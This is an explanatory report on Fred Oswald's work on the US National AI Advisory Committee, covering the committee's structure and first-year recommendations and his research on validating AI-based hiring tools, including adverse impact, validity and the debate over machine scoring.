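# Fred Oswald's work on the National AI Advisory Committee: the workforce and trustworthy AI

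## The committee and Oswald's appointment in 2022

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US President on AI. Congress ordered its creation in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Secretary of Commerce appointed the first 27 members in April 2022. One of them was Fred Oswald, a psychologist then at Rice University in Houston who studies how employers test, select and train people. His term ran from April 2022 to April 2025, according to the committee's archived membership page, *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025).

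The committee published most of its work under its collective name. Identifying Oswald's contributions therefore requires distinguishing between his own writing and remarks, the drafts of the small working groups he sat on, and the documents the whole committee adopted.

### Legal basis and duties

The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization act. It launched a National AI Initiative to coordinate federal work on AI. The committee advises the President and the White House office that runs the initiative. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, the founding charter from September 2021, lists the initiative's four purposes. The two general ones are to keep the country's lead in AI research and to coordinate that research across civilian, military and intelligence agencies. The two close to Oswald's field are to lead the world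 in developing and using trustworthy AI and to prepare present and future workers for AI in every sector of the economy.

Congress also wrote a list of thirteen subjects for advice into the law, in the section of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. Three of them matter most here:

- **The workforce (duty 4).** This covers the use of AI to train workers, the possible effects of "technological displacement" (machines taking over people's jobs), and training that leads to self-supporting work for people who face barriers to employment. The law names minorities, Native Americans, people on low incomes and people with disabilities.
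- **Societal issues (duty 10).** The committee advises on whether the initiative deals adequately with ethical, legal, safety and security questions.
- **Oversight and legal rights (duty 12).** This covers ways to oversee AI systems with or without regulation, responsibility when a system violates existing law, and the balance between innovation and individual rights.

None of the thirteen mentions hiring software, Oswald's own research subject. The committee could reach it only through these broader headings.

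The committee can only advise. The Secretary of Commerce assigned its administration to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. A NIST employee calls the meetings and approves every agenda. The 2021 charter estimated the yearly cost at about $300,000, plus one and a half staff positions. The renewed charter, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), raised the estimate to $750,000 and two positions.

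### How the Commerce Department chose the members

IPWatchdog's *Commerce Department Announces National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021) reported in September 2021 that the department had announced the committee, which did not yet have any members. The department called for nominations from the public on 8 September and closed the call on 25 October. It received 487 nominations in time, or about eighteen for each place, according to the committee's first-year report, NAIAC (2023). Nominees then went through a security and conflict-of-interest review. Each filed a financial disclosure statement and certified that they were not a registered lobbyist or foreign agent.

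On 14 April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce published the names of the committee's 27 members. Axios' *Biden administration takes step forward on AI policy* (2022) described the announcement as the administration's first substantive step to shape US policy on AI. Congress had asked for the committee's first report within a year of 1 January 2021, a deadline that passed more than three months before the members were announced.

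Members serve three-year terms, and the Secretary may appoint them to a second. They are unpaid but can claim travel expenses. The first members served as "special government employees", which made them subject to federal ethics rules. Members must stay out of any matter in which they, their spouse or their employer has a financial interest, unless an exception or a waiver applies. This rule was relevant to the committee because it had members from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, NVIDIA and Anthropic.

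The committee first met on 4 May 2022, by public webcast. In October, Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned to take a post in the Commerce Department, and the remaining 26 members signed the first-year report.

### Oswald's professional background

The Commerce Department listed Oswald by name and university and gave no reason for choosing him, but his biography in the first-year report makes the choice easy to understand. He was Professor of Psychological Sciences at Rice and held its Herbert S. Autrey Chair in Social Sciences. His discipline is industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, including how to select, train and assess them. The report includes biographies of 26 members and describes only Oswald as a psychologist.

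At Rice he directed the Organization and Workforce Laboratory, which studied workforce outcomes, such as employee performance, and the processes that precede them, such as recruitment and selection. The laboratory also developed and evaluated employment tests, and it applied modern data analysis to companies' and colleges' questions about their people. Much of this work involves measurement. An employer who scores applicants needs to know whether the scores are meaningful, regardless of whether they come from a paper test or a machine-learning model.

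Oswald's work already extended beyond university research. He was a former president of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), his field's professional society in the United States. He also chaired the Board on Human-Systems Integration at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The board studies how people and organizations work with technology and how to design technology to fit its users. When he became chair, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) quoted his list of questions for the board. One was how AI would continue to affect "the workforce, human-machine teams, and the nature of work". The others concerned human error in space flight, hospitals and nuclear power plants, and technology for home health care.

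A later SIOP biography dates that chairmanship from 2020 to 2025, so it overlapped with nearly all of his time on NAIAC. The biography also says he chaired the American Psychological Association's committee on psychological tests and assessment. He has since moved to the School of Education at the University of California, Irvine.

### The two working groups

MeriTalk reported that the committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, announced five working groups at the first meeting. Vogel runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that works on bias in AI. The groups covered trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, US competitiveness, and international cooperation, and each member joined two. Oswald joined Leadership in Trustworthy AI, led by Victoria Espinel, and Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity, led by Trooper Sanders. Espinel heads BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association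 of software companies. At the time, Sanders headed Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit that helped people claim public benefits.

The two groups drew on different parts of the committee, as their membership for the first year shows:

| Background | Leadership in Trustworthy AI | Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | David Danks (UC San Diego), Daniel E. Ho (Stanford), Ayanna Howard (Ohio State), Jon Kleinberg (Cornell), Fred Oswald (Rice) | Fred Oswald (Rice), Frank Pasquale (Brooklyn Law School) |
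| Companies | Paula Goldman (Salesforce), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Liz O'Sullivan (Vera), Navrina Singh (Credo AI) | Sayan Chakraborty (Workday), Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Reggie Townsend (SAS Institute) |
| Trade association | Victoria Espinel, chair (BSA) | None |
| Unions | None | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO) |
| Nonprofits | Janet Haven (Data & Society) | Trooper Sanders, chair (Benefits Data Trust), Susan Gonzales (AIandYou) |

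Vogel and the vice chair, James Manyika of Google, sat on all five groups because of their positions. Apart from them, only Oswald and Montgomery belonged to both groups in the table. Together, the two groups were responsible for advising on the workforce, societal issues, legal oversight and regional opportunities. Oswald could therefore take part in the early discussion of nearly everything the committee later recommended about workers, and much of what it recommended about trust.

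Other members there also knew about AI in hiring. Ballantyne directs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and her biography lists AI in hiring, performance tracking and the surveillance of workers among her subjects. Chakraborty was co-president of Workday, which sells personnel software to employers. A passage on hiring tools in a committee document could have come from either of them or from a member of another group, so its similarity to Oswald's research is weak evidence that he wrote it.

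The working groups gathered information and drafted text. The committee heard outside speakers in public, and at its October 2022 meeting it held a panel on each of Oswald's two subjects. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, spoke on the workforce panel with Karen Levy, an information scientist at Cornell, and Daniel Chasen of the HR Policy Association, an employers' group. They discussed AI in professions such as nursing and teaching, and argued that workers should have a say in how their employers adopt it. On the trustworthy AI panel, three university researchers, Renée Cummings, Kadija Ferryman and Michele Gilman, discussed what the government was doing well and badly in promoting fair and unbiased systems. Federal agencies, including the Department of Labor, briefed the working groups separately.

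A working group's draft became advice only after the full committee had debated and adopted it. The charter did not allow subcommittees to send recommendations directly to the President, the White House office or NIST. A quorum was a simple majority of members without a conflict of interest, or exactly half if the membership was an even number, so 13 of the 26 members were enough. The committee reorganized its working groups after the first year.

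### Trustworthy AI and the NIST framework

The committee took its definition of trustworthy AI from a NIST document of January 2023, which lists seven characteristics. Trustworthy AI is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, and protective of privacy. The people behind it are accountable for it and open about how it works, and users can get an explanation of its results and understand them. It is also fair, meaning that someone has looked for harmful bias and is managing it. Psychologists who build employment tests also use "validity" and "reliability", with their own technical meanings, so part of this vocabulary was already familiar to Oswald.

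The document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), usually shortened to AI RMF. Congress had asked for it in the same Act that created the committee. It is guidance for any organization that designs, builds, sells or uses AI, in any industry, and nobody has to follow it. At its core are four functions:

- **Govern:** set the policies and responsibilities for handling AI risk across the whole organization.
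- **Map:** work out where a system will operate, whom it will affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test and track the risks found in that way.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to act on, and act.

Governing is continuous. An organization can carry out the other three for one system or at one stage in a system's life.

The committee also took its definition of an AI system from the framework: a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot and a simple statistical program that ranks job applicants.

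NIST wrote the framework and also staffed the committee, which in its first-year report urged the government to support the framework and to fund NIST's work on AI. The committee therefore had ties to the institute whose work it recommended, although its members were free to disagree with NIST and the framework also had wide support outside the committee. As of 2026, NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

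### Collective reports and personal statements

The members describe the first-year report in its introduction as the consensus of the full committee, and add in the acknowledgements that it "does not necessarily represent the complete opinion of each individual Committee member". These statements are compatible, because a member can accept the report as a whole while disliking parts of it or wishing it included things they had argued for.

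Haven, O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale, each of whom shared a working group with Oswald, wrote a joint statement for the back of the report. They had wanted the committee to build its work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House document of October 2022, and they called the report's mention of it insufficient. They also asked for new protections for workers whose employers use algorithms to hire, fire, monitor and manage them. Ten of the 26 members contributed personal statements, alone or jointly. Oswald did not, but that is not evidence that he agreed with every line of the report or that he dissented.

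Members could also speak for themselves elsewhere, but if they mentioned their membership in a personal statement, the charter required a disclaimer that the views were their own and not those of the committee, NIST, the Commerce Department, the President or other listed offices. When Haven's institute, Data & Society, republished the joint statement as a *Member Perspective*, the text began with a disclaimer naming nearly all of these offices. The 2024 charter kept the rule and added the US government as a whole to the list.

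What Oswald says about NAIAC in an interview or a talk given in his personal capacity is evidence of his own views. Attributing those views to the committee, or a committee recommendation to him, requires another record that connects the two, such as the minutes of a meeting.

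## Oswald's research on AI in hiring

Oswald had published on AI in hiring before the Commerce Department appointed him to the committee. *Where's the I-O?* (Gonzalez, Capman and colleagues, 2019), which he wrote with four others, discusses machine learning in the systems companies use to manage talent. "I-O" stands for industrial-organizational psychology. Two years later, he published a longer and more critical article with Nancy Tippins and S. Morton McPhail. *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* (Tippins, Oswald and McPhail, 2021) examines the games, video interviews and data-mining programs that employers had begun to use on applicants. The three state that they contributed equally, so Oswald is responsible for the whole article, though readers can't tell which parts he wrote.

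The authors argue that any program that helps decide whom to hire is an employment test, as US guidelines have defined the term since 1978, and needs the same evidence as any other test. They do not oppose AI tools, but in their view many, perhaps most, lacked that evidence or at least did not make it public.

### What the tools measure

Tippins and colleagues distinguish a hiring tool's technology, data and algorithm, which sales material tends to treat as one thing. The technology is the game or video interview that the applicant sees. A video interview can measure many different traits, so evidence of validity has to concern a particular score used for a particular job, not video interviews in general.

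The data range from answers applicants give deliberately to behavior they hardly control. A game can record every mouse click and the time between clicks. Interview software can record words, voice quality and facial movements. An algorithm then looks for patterns that predict some outcome, such as supervisors' ratings of employees. Its developers check the predictions on people whose data it has not yet processed. Oswald and his coauthors expect the quality of the data to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

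They take the practical appeal seriously. One employer reported receiving 500,000 résumés a year for its sales jobs. At one minute each, reading them would take more than 1,000 working days.

Besides speed, vendors advertised less bias, better prediction and less adverse impact (a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group than for another). The authors accept that AI could reduce human bias and widen the pool of candidates, but they call the available evidence "scarce to nonexistent". They cite a 2020 review of 18 vendors by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that vendors were generally not forthcoming about their practices.

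Their sharpest argument is that a random-number generator can cut down a large pool of applicants in seconds, with no adverse impact and no AI, but is useless for finding good employees. An employer who knows only that a tool is fast and produces equal pass rates therefore doesn't know whether it selects good employees.

### Job analysis, reliability and validity

Psychologists in Oswald's field start with a job analysis, in which they study a job's tasks and work out which knowledge, skills and abilities a person needs to do them. The results determine what a test should measure and what counts as good performance. Tippins and colleagues describe what can go wrong without a job analysis. Suppose past leadership experience predicts managers' performance ratings, and men have higher ratings because they get and accept more chances to lead. A program that learns from those ratings may reward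 applicants for being men.

A test also has to be reliable, meaning an applicant who retakes it a week later should score about the same. Machines can have an advantage here, because human interviewers often disagree with each other. But a game score may depend partly on skill with a mouse, and talkative applicants give a language program more words to score. Some vendors also update their algorithms constantly, even after every test, so an applicant who qualifies today could fail tomorrow without having changed.

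Validity is the strength of the evidence for using a score in a given way. In hiring, the usual evidence is a correlation between test scores and a measure of job performance, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Psychologists have decades of such results for older tests, so they know roughly what to expect. The authors say most of their colleagues would distrust a correlation of 0.75 between a structured interview and job performance as too good to be true. In 2021, the authors knew of no comparable body of results for machine-learning tools.

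Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a hiring test that predicts performance also needs an explanation. The article gives the hypothetical example of a program that finds that coursework in theology predicts success in sales. Some psychologists would use the result and regard an explanation as nice to have. Others would want to know why it holds before rejecting anyone over it. The article leaves the question open, though it clearly favors explanation. An employer who understands why a test works can improve it, and can better judge whether it will work for another job or a different pool of applicants.

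### Adverse impact: an invented example

Suppose a hiring tool passes 60 of 200 applicants from group A, or 30%, and 18 of 100 from group B, or 18%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.6. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978, treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to pass 24 applicants from group B, six more than it did.

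When there are few applicants, a low ratio can arise by chance. In this example the gap between the groups is about 2.2 standard deviations, a little more than chance would usually produce. With half as many applicants and the same pass rates, it would be 1.6. Researchers therefore often combine measures. *Measuring Personality through Images*, a validation study of a picture-based personality test, counted a group difference only when at least two of three signs were present: a ratio below 0.8, a medium to large effect size, and a gap of more than two standard deviations. The invented tool shows two of the three.

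The ratio compares pass rates and doesn't measure validity, which is how well a tool predicts job performance. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 may therefore predict performance well, badly or not at all.

A ratio of 0.6 also does not prove unlawful discrimination, though it is a reason to inquire further. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, once a complainant shows such a disparity, the employer must show that the practice is "job related" and consistent with business necessity. Under the Guidelines, employers should also look for alternatives that are at least as valid and have less adverse impact.

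Now suppose the employer finds a correlation of 0.3 between the tool's scores and later job performance. The scores account for 9% of the variation in performance (0.3 squared). If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 applicants with above-median scores would be above-median performers, compared with 50 if the employer chose at random. If the 78 of 300 applicants the tool passed were the top scorers, they would on average perform about 0.37 standard deviations better than the whole pool. That gain is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but the scores are a weak basis for confidence about any one person.

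The correlation would help the employer's legal case but wouldn't decide it. A court might still ask whether the scores predict equally well for both groups, whether the performance ratings are themselves biased, and whether another test would predict performance as well while passing more of group B. Tippins and colleagues say it is unresolved whether a correlation alone can establish job relatedness under the Guidelines.

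The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination and is the agency most closely associated with the Guidelines, plans to rescind them. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, would take effect in January 2027, and would not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal then went to the White House for review. Rescinding the Guidelines would not change Title VII, which itself contains the job-relatedness test. The EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan that it can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

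### What the authors asked for

Tippins and colleagues want vendors to document their work well enough for an outsider to judge it. A vendor should explain where the data came from, how it cleaned them and how it handled missing values. It should also disclose how many algorithms it tried and whether it chose one only after seeing the results, a practice they call suspect.

Employers should examine evidence of reliability and validity before they rely on a tool. The article is less definite about what they owe applicants. It describes positions on data that applicants cannot control, such as their faces and voices, ranging from using all of it to using none. Its authors call informed consent the more moderate approach. Illinois has required this consent since 2020 for video interviews that employers analyze with AI.

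The authors addressed their main request to their own profession. SIOP, the society Oswald once led, publishes the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, the field's guide to employment testing. The authors asked SIOP to sponsor guidance on applying the *Principles* to AI tools, but did not want to rewrite them. They also urged psychologists to learn machine learning and work with data scientists, software developers and lawyers.

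The article raises eleven concerns, attaches questions to each, and deliberately leaves most of them unanswered. Oswald and his coauthors tested no tool and collected no new data, so the article is better evidence of the standards Oswald wanted than of how well any product met them.

The profession has since done some of what they asked. SIOP (2024) published five minimum criteria for AI-based assessments in hiring and promotion. One is that developers document every step and decision so that others can verify and audit the work. The statement lists the 2021 article as further reading. According to his SIOP biography, Oswald also represents the American Psychological Association on the committee managing the revision of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the other professional text that the article relies on.

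### His research during the committee years

Oswald also builds such tools. In the 2021 article, he and his co-authors had complained that employers skip job analysis because it takes up managers' time. In *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing Approach*, Putka, Oswald and colleagues (2023) tried to make it less time-consuming. The usual method is to collect ratings through surveys, interviews or focus groups, which is a heavy burden when an organization has many jobs. They instead trained a program to read job descriptions and task statements and estimate how important various kinds of knowledge, skill and ability are to a job, and how well various interests describe the work. They then tested whether its estimates were accurate enough to replace ratings by people.

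This program rates jobs, not applicants, so it avoids most of the privacy and consent problems of a scored video interview. Its mistakes could still affect applicants, because an employer who bases a test on a wrong list of job requirements will measure the wrong things.

In *Artificial intelligence, machine learning, and big data*, Woo, Tay and Oswald (2024) took a broader, more hopeful view and discussed how these methods could improve theory and knowledge about people at work.

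He is also a co-principal investigator on a four-year study, funded by the National Science Foundation, of how AI affects recruiting, screening and hiring. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, leads the study. According to McCaig's *New NSF grant to fund study of how AI affects hiring process*, the researchers want to find out whether AI selects candidates as well as traditional methods, or better. Oswald said that employers who pay for such assessments trust them to be fair, and asked "how do they know when AI-based assessments are high quality". Stoyanovich had already worked on part of this question with Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022). *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* describes how outsiders can audit hiring tools that predict personality, by checking whether the tools' scores are stable.

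### The case for machine scoring

The strongest reply to the 2021 article comes from Michael Campion, a management professor at Purdue University who works in the same field. He thinks the missing evidence now exists. In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, Campion (2025) reviewed nearly twenty studies published since 2016 and concluded that machine learning can meet the field's basic requirements. He says that "a fear of the unknown" dominated the early literature.

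His case rests on three results. Machine scores agree with human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other, with a correlation of about 0.60. Machine scores also predict job performance about as well as mental ability tests do, with a correlation of about 0.20 as measured and 0.40 after statistical corrections. Such corrections typically allow for error in performance ratings and for the absence of rejected applicants from the data. Finally, none of the main studies found that machine scoring increased adverse impact.

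In the 2021 article, Tippins and colleagues doubted vendors' claims to have eased an old dilemma: tests that predict performance well often have more adverse impact. Campion and his co-authors tested directly whether it could be eased in *Using natural language processing to increase prediction and reduce subgroup differences* (2024), with four samples totaling 1,828 people, in selection for a US military officer training school. They used software to score what applicants had written. The scores showed smaller racial differences than mental ability tests did, and they predicted performance in training even after the researchers accounted for the selection board's ratings.

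*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a paper on Amazon's research site, reports more modest results for a language model trained to score answers in a job simulation. The model's scores correlated between 0.66 and 0.74 with human scores, but between 0.08 and 0.21 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, or 0.17 to 0.25 after correction. Adding the model's scores to the existing tests explained a further 2.8% of the variation in those ratings. The invented tool's 0.3 would be a good result by comparison.

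The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Campion's best evidence comes from published studies of software that scores the content of what applicants write or say. Oswald and his co-authors worried most about faces, voices, scraped data and products whose vendors published little. They had already granted that algorithmic scoring could be more consistent than human judgment, and so fairer, "so long as job-relevant information is being scored". They also suggested that machine learning should have to beat the results of older tests. By Campion's figures, it predicts about as well as mental ability tests, so the case for it depends on lower cost and perhaps less adverse impact. Campion concedes that nobody has yet shown that personality scores from machine learning predict job performance.

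He goes too far when he calls machine learning "incapable of subjectivity and bias". A program does apply the same rule to everyone, but it can learn a biased rule. According to a footnote in the 2021 article, AI may not reduce bias if the data are biased. The picture-based personality test shows how this can happen. Its group differences were similar to those in the questionnaire-based measure, and the researchers traced them to the questionnaire scores, not the pictures.

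Evidence from actual hiring is also less reassuring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analyzed 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. Of the applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported the study for Fortune under a headline that said bias had tainted over 25% of Black applicants. But the figure is a share of applications, not applicants, and adverse impact does not by itself prove bias. The percentages do not show whether the scores predicted performance, or whether human recruiters would have done better, so they do not refute Campion.

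Bommasani and colleagues also found that, among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. This problem is not among the eleven concerns of 2021. Psychologists usually validate a test for one employer and one job at a time. When many employers buy from the same vendor, a person its algorithms score badly may have few other places to apply.

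## The first-year report of May 2023

The committee posted a draft of its first report online in April 2023 and debated it in public at the Commerce Department on 25 April. The final version is dated May 2023. By 22 June the committee had delivered it to President Biden, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. The official copy was on the government's ai.gov website, and NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), a list of the committee's publications, links to an archived version.

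NAIAC set out 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes. NAIAC (2024), a later summary of the committee's work, gives the same totals.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence | 5 | 10 |
| Leadership in Research and Development | 3 | 3 |
| Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity | 2 | 6 |
| International Cooperation | 4 | 5 |

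Sixteen of the 24 actions fall under themes that share a name with one of Oswald's two working groups, but that count overstates his groups' share. The committee had five groups and only four themes. Seven of the ten actions on trustworthy AI concern posts, coordination and funding inside the federal government, which was largely the assigned subject of the group on US competitiveness. Oswald was not in that group. The other three actions cover the use of NIST's risk framework, help for small organizations, and the enforcement of civil rights law, which are closer to his own group's task.

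### Trustworthy AI

The committee wanted federal agencies to manage AI risks with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or something similar. It proposed that the President start with a pilot program, created by executive order, in which at least three agencies would use the framework and report within a year on the benefits, the difficulties and the prospects for wider use. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management for the White House, or another suitable body would then review the results and look for ways to expand the program.

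To encourage private companies to adopt the voluntary framework, the committee suggested training, shared examples and financial pressure. OMB could guide agencies toward contractors that had adopted it or a similar framework, and the government could attach conditions to federal funding.

A footnote gives hiring as an example of a "profile", which adapts NIST's framework to a particular use. The framework contains the same example, so the example isn't evidence that Oswald, who studies hiring, wrote the footnote.

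The pilot would have collected agencies' experience without showing whether the framework reduced harm, because the committee did not define success or propose a comparison with agencies that carried on as before. There was also reason to doubt that an order would be enough. According to the committee's appendix, 36 of 40 cabinet-level and independent regulatory agencies had not published the AI plans called for in a 2019 executive order.

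The committee advised agencies to ask first whether AI is the right tool, make vendors substantiate their claims, and compare a new system's performance with the existing way of doing the work. In their 2021 article, Oswald, Tippins and McPhail made similar demands of employers who buy hiring tools. But the committee's advice is part of the material on federal leadership, which draws heavily on research into agencies' compliance by Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor on the committee, and two co-authors. Ho belonged to both the trustworthy AI group and the competitiveness group, so he is at least as likely a source as Oswald.

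#### Small and medium-sized organizations

Small organizations rarely have the money or staff for a department that checks AI systems. The committee proposed a task force drawn from the Small Business Administration, NIST, the National Science Foundation and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. The task force would also include people from industry, universities and affected communities.

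The task force would set up a new body, with public and private funding, to develop and validate practical methods for building and assessing trustworthy AI, train people to use them, and publish everything free of charge. The body might also build testbeds for trying systems under realistic conditions and recruit a "reserve corps" of outside experts. Most of its projects would have to address needs raised by the public and affected communities.

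The committee expected companies to help pay for this but did not want commercial interests to guide the work. It asked for stable funding over several years but did not name a sum. An employer with 50 staff and no psychologist could have used such a body to check a vendor's hiring test, although the committee did not mention that case.

#### Discrimination law and its enforcement

The committee warned that employers can violate existing law by using AI tools for recruiting, hiring and monitoring employees if the tools discriminate against people in protected groups. It based the warning on statements from the Justice Department and the EEOC, which had already told employers that using such tools can violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Employers therefore can't assume that existing law doesn't cover the tools they buy from vendors.

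The committee was concerned about whether anyone could enforce that law. Applicants and civil rights agencies often cannot see what data a company's tool uses, how it handles demographic information or how its results differ between groups. Yet to sue, they usually have to identify a particular policy or practice, or show that someone plausibly suffered discrimination because of a protected status. The Justice Department's program on civil rights and AI listed one attorney, though the department had asked for 24 full-time employees, 15 of them attorneys.

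NAIAC recommended at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department to hire staff with the right technical expertise, endorsing a figure from the department's own budget request. It also suggested fellowships and temporary assignments to bring in technologists, and asked the government to determine whether it would help to make wider use of civil investigative demands, which are orders to hand over documents or information during an investigation. The Justice Department could already issue them in cases involving antitrust or fraud against the government. The EEOC already had subpoena power in job discrimination cases, so investigations of hiring tools did not depend on this proposal.

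None of the 24 actions deals specifically with hiring tools. The committee adopted NIST's definition of trustworthy AI, which begins with "valid and reliable", but did not explain what evidence an employer would need to show that a hiring score is either. The report presents Oswald's main research subject as a legal risk and omits the measurement questions he had written about.

### Labor market data

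The committee's main proposal for workers was better statistics. The proposal began with a forecast from the consulting firm McKinsey that, in about 60% of jobs, at least a third of the activities could be automated by 2030. That forecast covers tasks that machines could do, not how many jobs will disappear, so the government needs data to find out what is happening to jobs.

The Workforce and Labor Market Information system (WLMI) is the federal and state system of statistics on jobs, wages and skills. The Secretary of Labor administers it, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) develops it with state offices. It often provides important national figures based on surveys, but the committee found it too slow and too coarse for local decisions. For example, a national survey may show that clerical employment is falling, but a community college can't use it to find out whether local employers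 have stopped hiring clerks this spring, or which skills would help clerks find other work.

The committee connected this problem to "skills-based" employment, in which employers look at what people can do and put less weight on their degrees. It cited Maryland, Colorado, Utah and the federal government as examples. It argued that AI, with good data and privacy protections, could find patterns in information about skills and help workers and employers respond to change. The committee also expected this approach to open jobs to people from underrepresented groups. That depends partly on how employers assess skills. The report does not discuss the risk that an unreliable test could replace a degree requirement and still turn away capable people.

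#### The proposed remedy

The Labor Department had already begun to modernize the system, and an earlier advisory committee had asked for more accurate local data after the economic disruption of the pandemic. NAIAC urged the department to prioritize this work and request enough money for it. The near-term goal was real-time data detailed enough to support accurate conclusions about states, regions and localities.

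For the 2023 budget year, the administration had requested $673.4 million for the BLS, about 15% more than the $587 million under the previous year's temporary funding law. The committee wanted the administration to keep making robust requests and to include money specifically for state computer systems. It also asked the department to publish an indicator of AI's probable effects on jobs, with recommendations on which skills to learn.

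The committee asked the department to study gig workers in particular, who take short jobs often arranged through an app. The study would cover how this work affects their health and well-being, how technology might harm them, and where it creates new opportunities. The committee also wanted data on the effects of changing employment structures, especially how employers classify workers. This classification often decides whether a person counts as an employee, with the legal protections that follow, or as an independent contractor.

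More detailed data carry a privacy risk. If a county has one hospital, a table of local nurses' wages is effectively a table of that hospital's wages. The committee therefore asked the Labor Department to follow the Census Bureau's rules, which allow the information to be used only for statistics and forbid publishing anything that identifies a particular person or establishment. These rules would sometimes force the department to withhold the local figures that the committee wanted, and the committee did not say how to balance privacy against detail.

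Reggie Townsend of SAS Institute, who sat on the workforce group with Oswald, defended the emphasis on data at a Brookings Institution panel on 26 April 2023, speaking for himself. According to the transcript, Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023), he expected AI to displace some workers, called an assessment of present and future skills "a necessary first step", and said more precise proposals could come later. Susan Gonzales, another member of the group, also spoke for herself at the event. She said public discussion concentrated on schoolchildren and doctoral students and overlooked people already at work.

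Gonzales's criticism also fits the report. Only one of the six workforce actions, the data proposal, addresses workers in general. The other five aim to build a federal workforce that can use AI. They include training for current staff, short-term posts for outside experts, and a digital service academy with a first class of 500 students, who would owe the government five years' service. The committee also wanted easier immigration for technology specialists. It made no proposal for retraining or income support for people who lose their jobs to AI, even though Congress had listed technological displacement among the committee's subjects.

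### Measuring AI in its social setting

The research chapter contains the passages closest to Oswald's interest in measurement. In it, the committee called for more sociotechnical research, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it. For instance, a hiring program may score résumés accurately in a laboratory but work badly in an office where recruiters ignore its scores or follow them blindly.

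The committee asked NIST to develop this kind of testing further. It wanted "clear, specific, repeatable metrics and testing methodologies", with standard reference data, that organizations could apply without much effort. In psychologists' terms, a repeatable metric is somewhat like a reliable test, and an evaluation in the real setting helps to show whether the metric is valid for its purpose.

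Oswald was not a member of the research and development working group, which was responsible for this theme. However, five of its members sat with him on one of his own groups, and the chapter cites experts who had spoken on the trustworthy AI panel in October 2022. His ideas could have reached the drafters through these people, but they could also have got the same ideas from others. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a member of the research group, wrote in his individual statement that "You can't manage what you can't measure" and that many of the committee's recommendations served this goal.

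### The objection from four members

Four of Oswald's working-group colleagues, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, supported many of the recommendations but wanted a different foundation for them. In the joint statement that Data & Society republished, they wrote that the challenges of AI governance are "not only immediate and tactical", and that the committee should work strategically from lasting core values. They wanted it to start from people's rights, as the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* does, and to put civil and human rights before corporate concerns.

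This would have led to different recommendations. The four wanted Congress to pass new laws, beginning with comprehensive protection for personal data. They also wanted audits and impact assessments with public participation, and ways to repair any harm. They sought new protections for workers managed by algorithms, especially those in low-wage and insecure jobs.

The arguments for the committee's approach were mostly practical. NIST had just published its framework after long consultation, and companies, civil rights organizations and members of Congress had received it well. The framework could apply to any industry and any use of AI, and agencies could adopt it without waiting for Congress. Federal agencies had also confirmed that existing discrimination law covers algorithms, so more investigators could be of some help immediately. Victoria Espinel, who led the trustworthy AI group, argued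 in her own statement that wider use of the framework would help turn principles into practice.

The two sides shared many values. In its introduction, the committee calls for strong defenses against algorithmic discrimination and says that people deserve to know when a machine is making decisions about them and to have recourse, such as human intervention. The two sides disagreed about whether these protections should be enforceable rights that an organization owes to everyone or aims that it pursues while managing its own risks.

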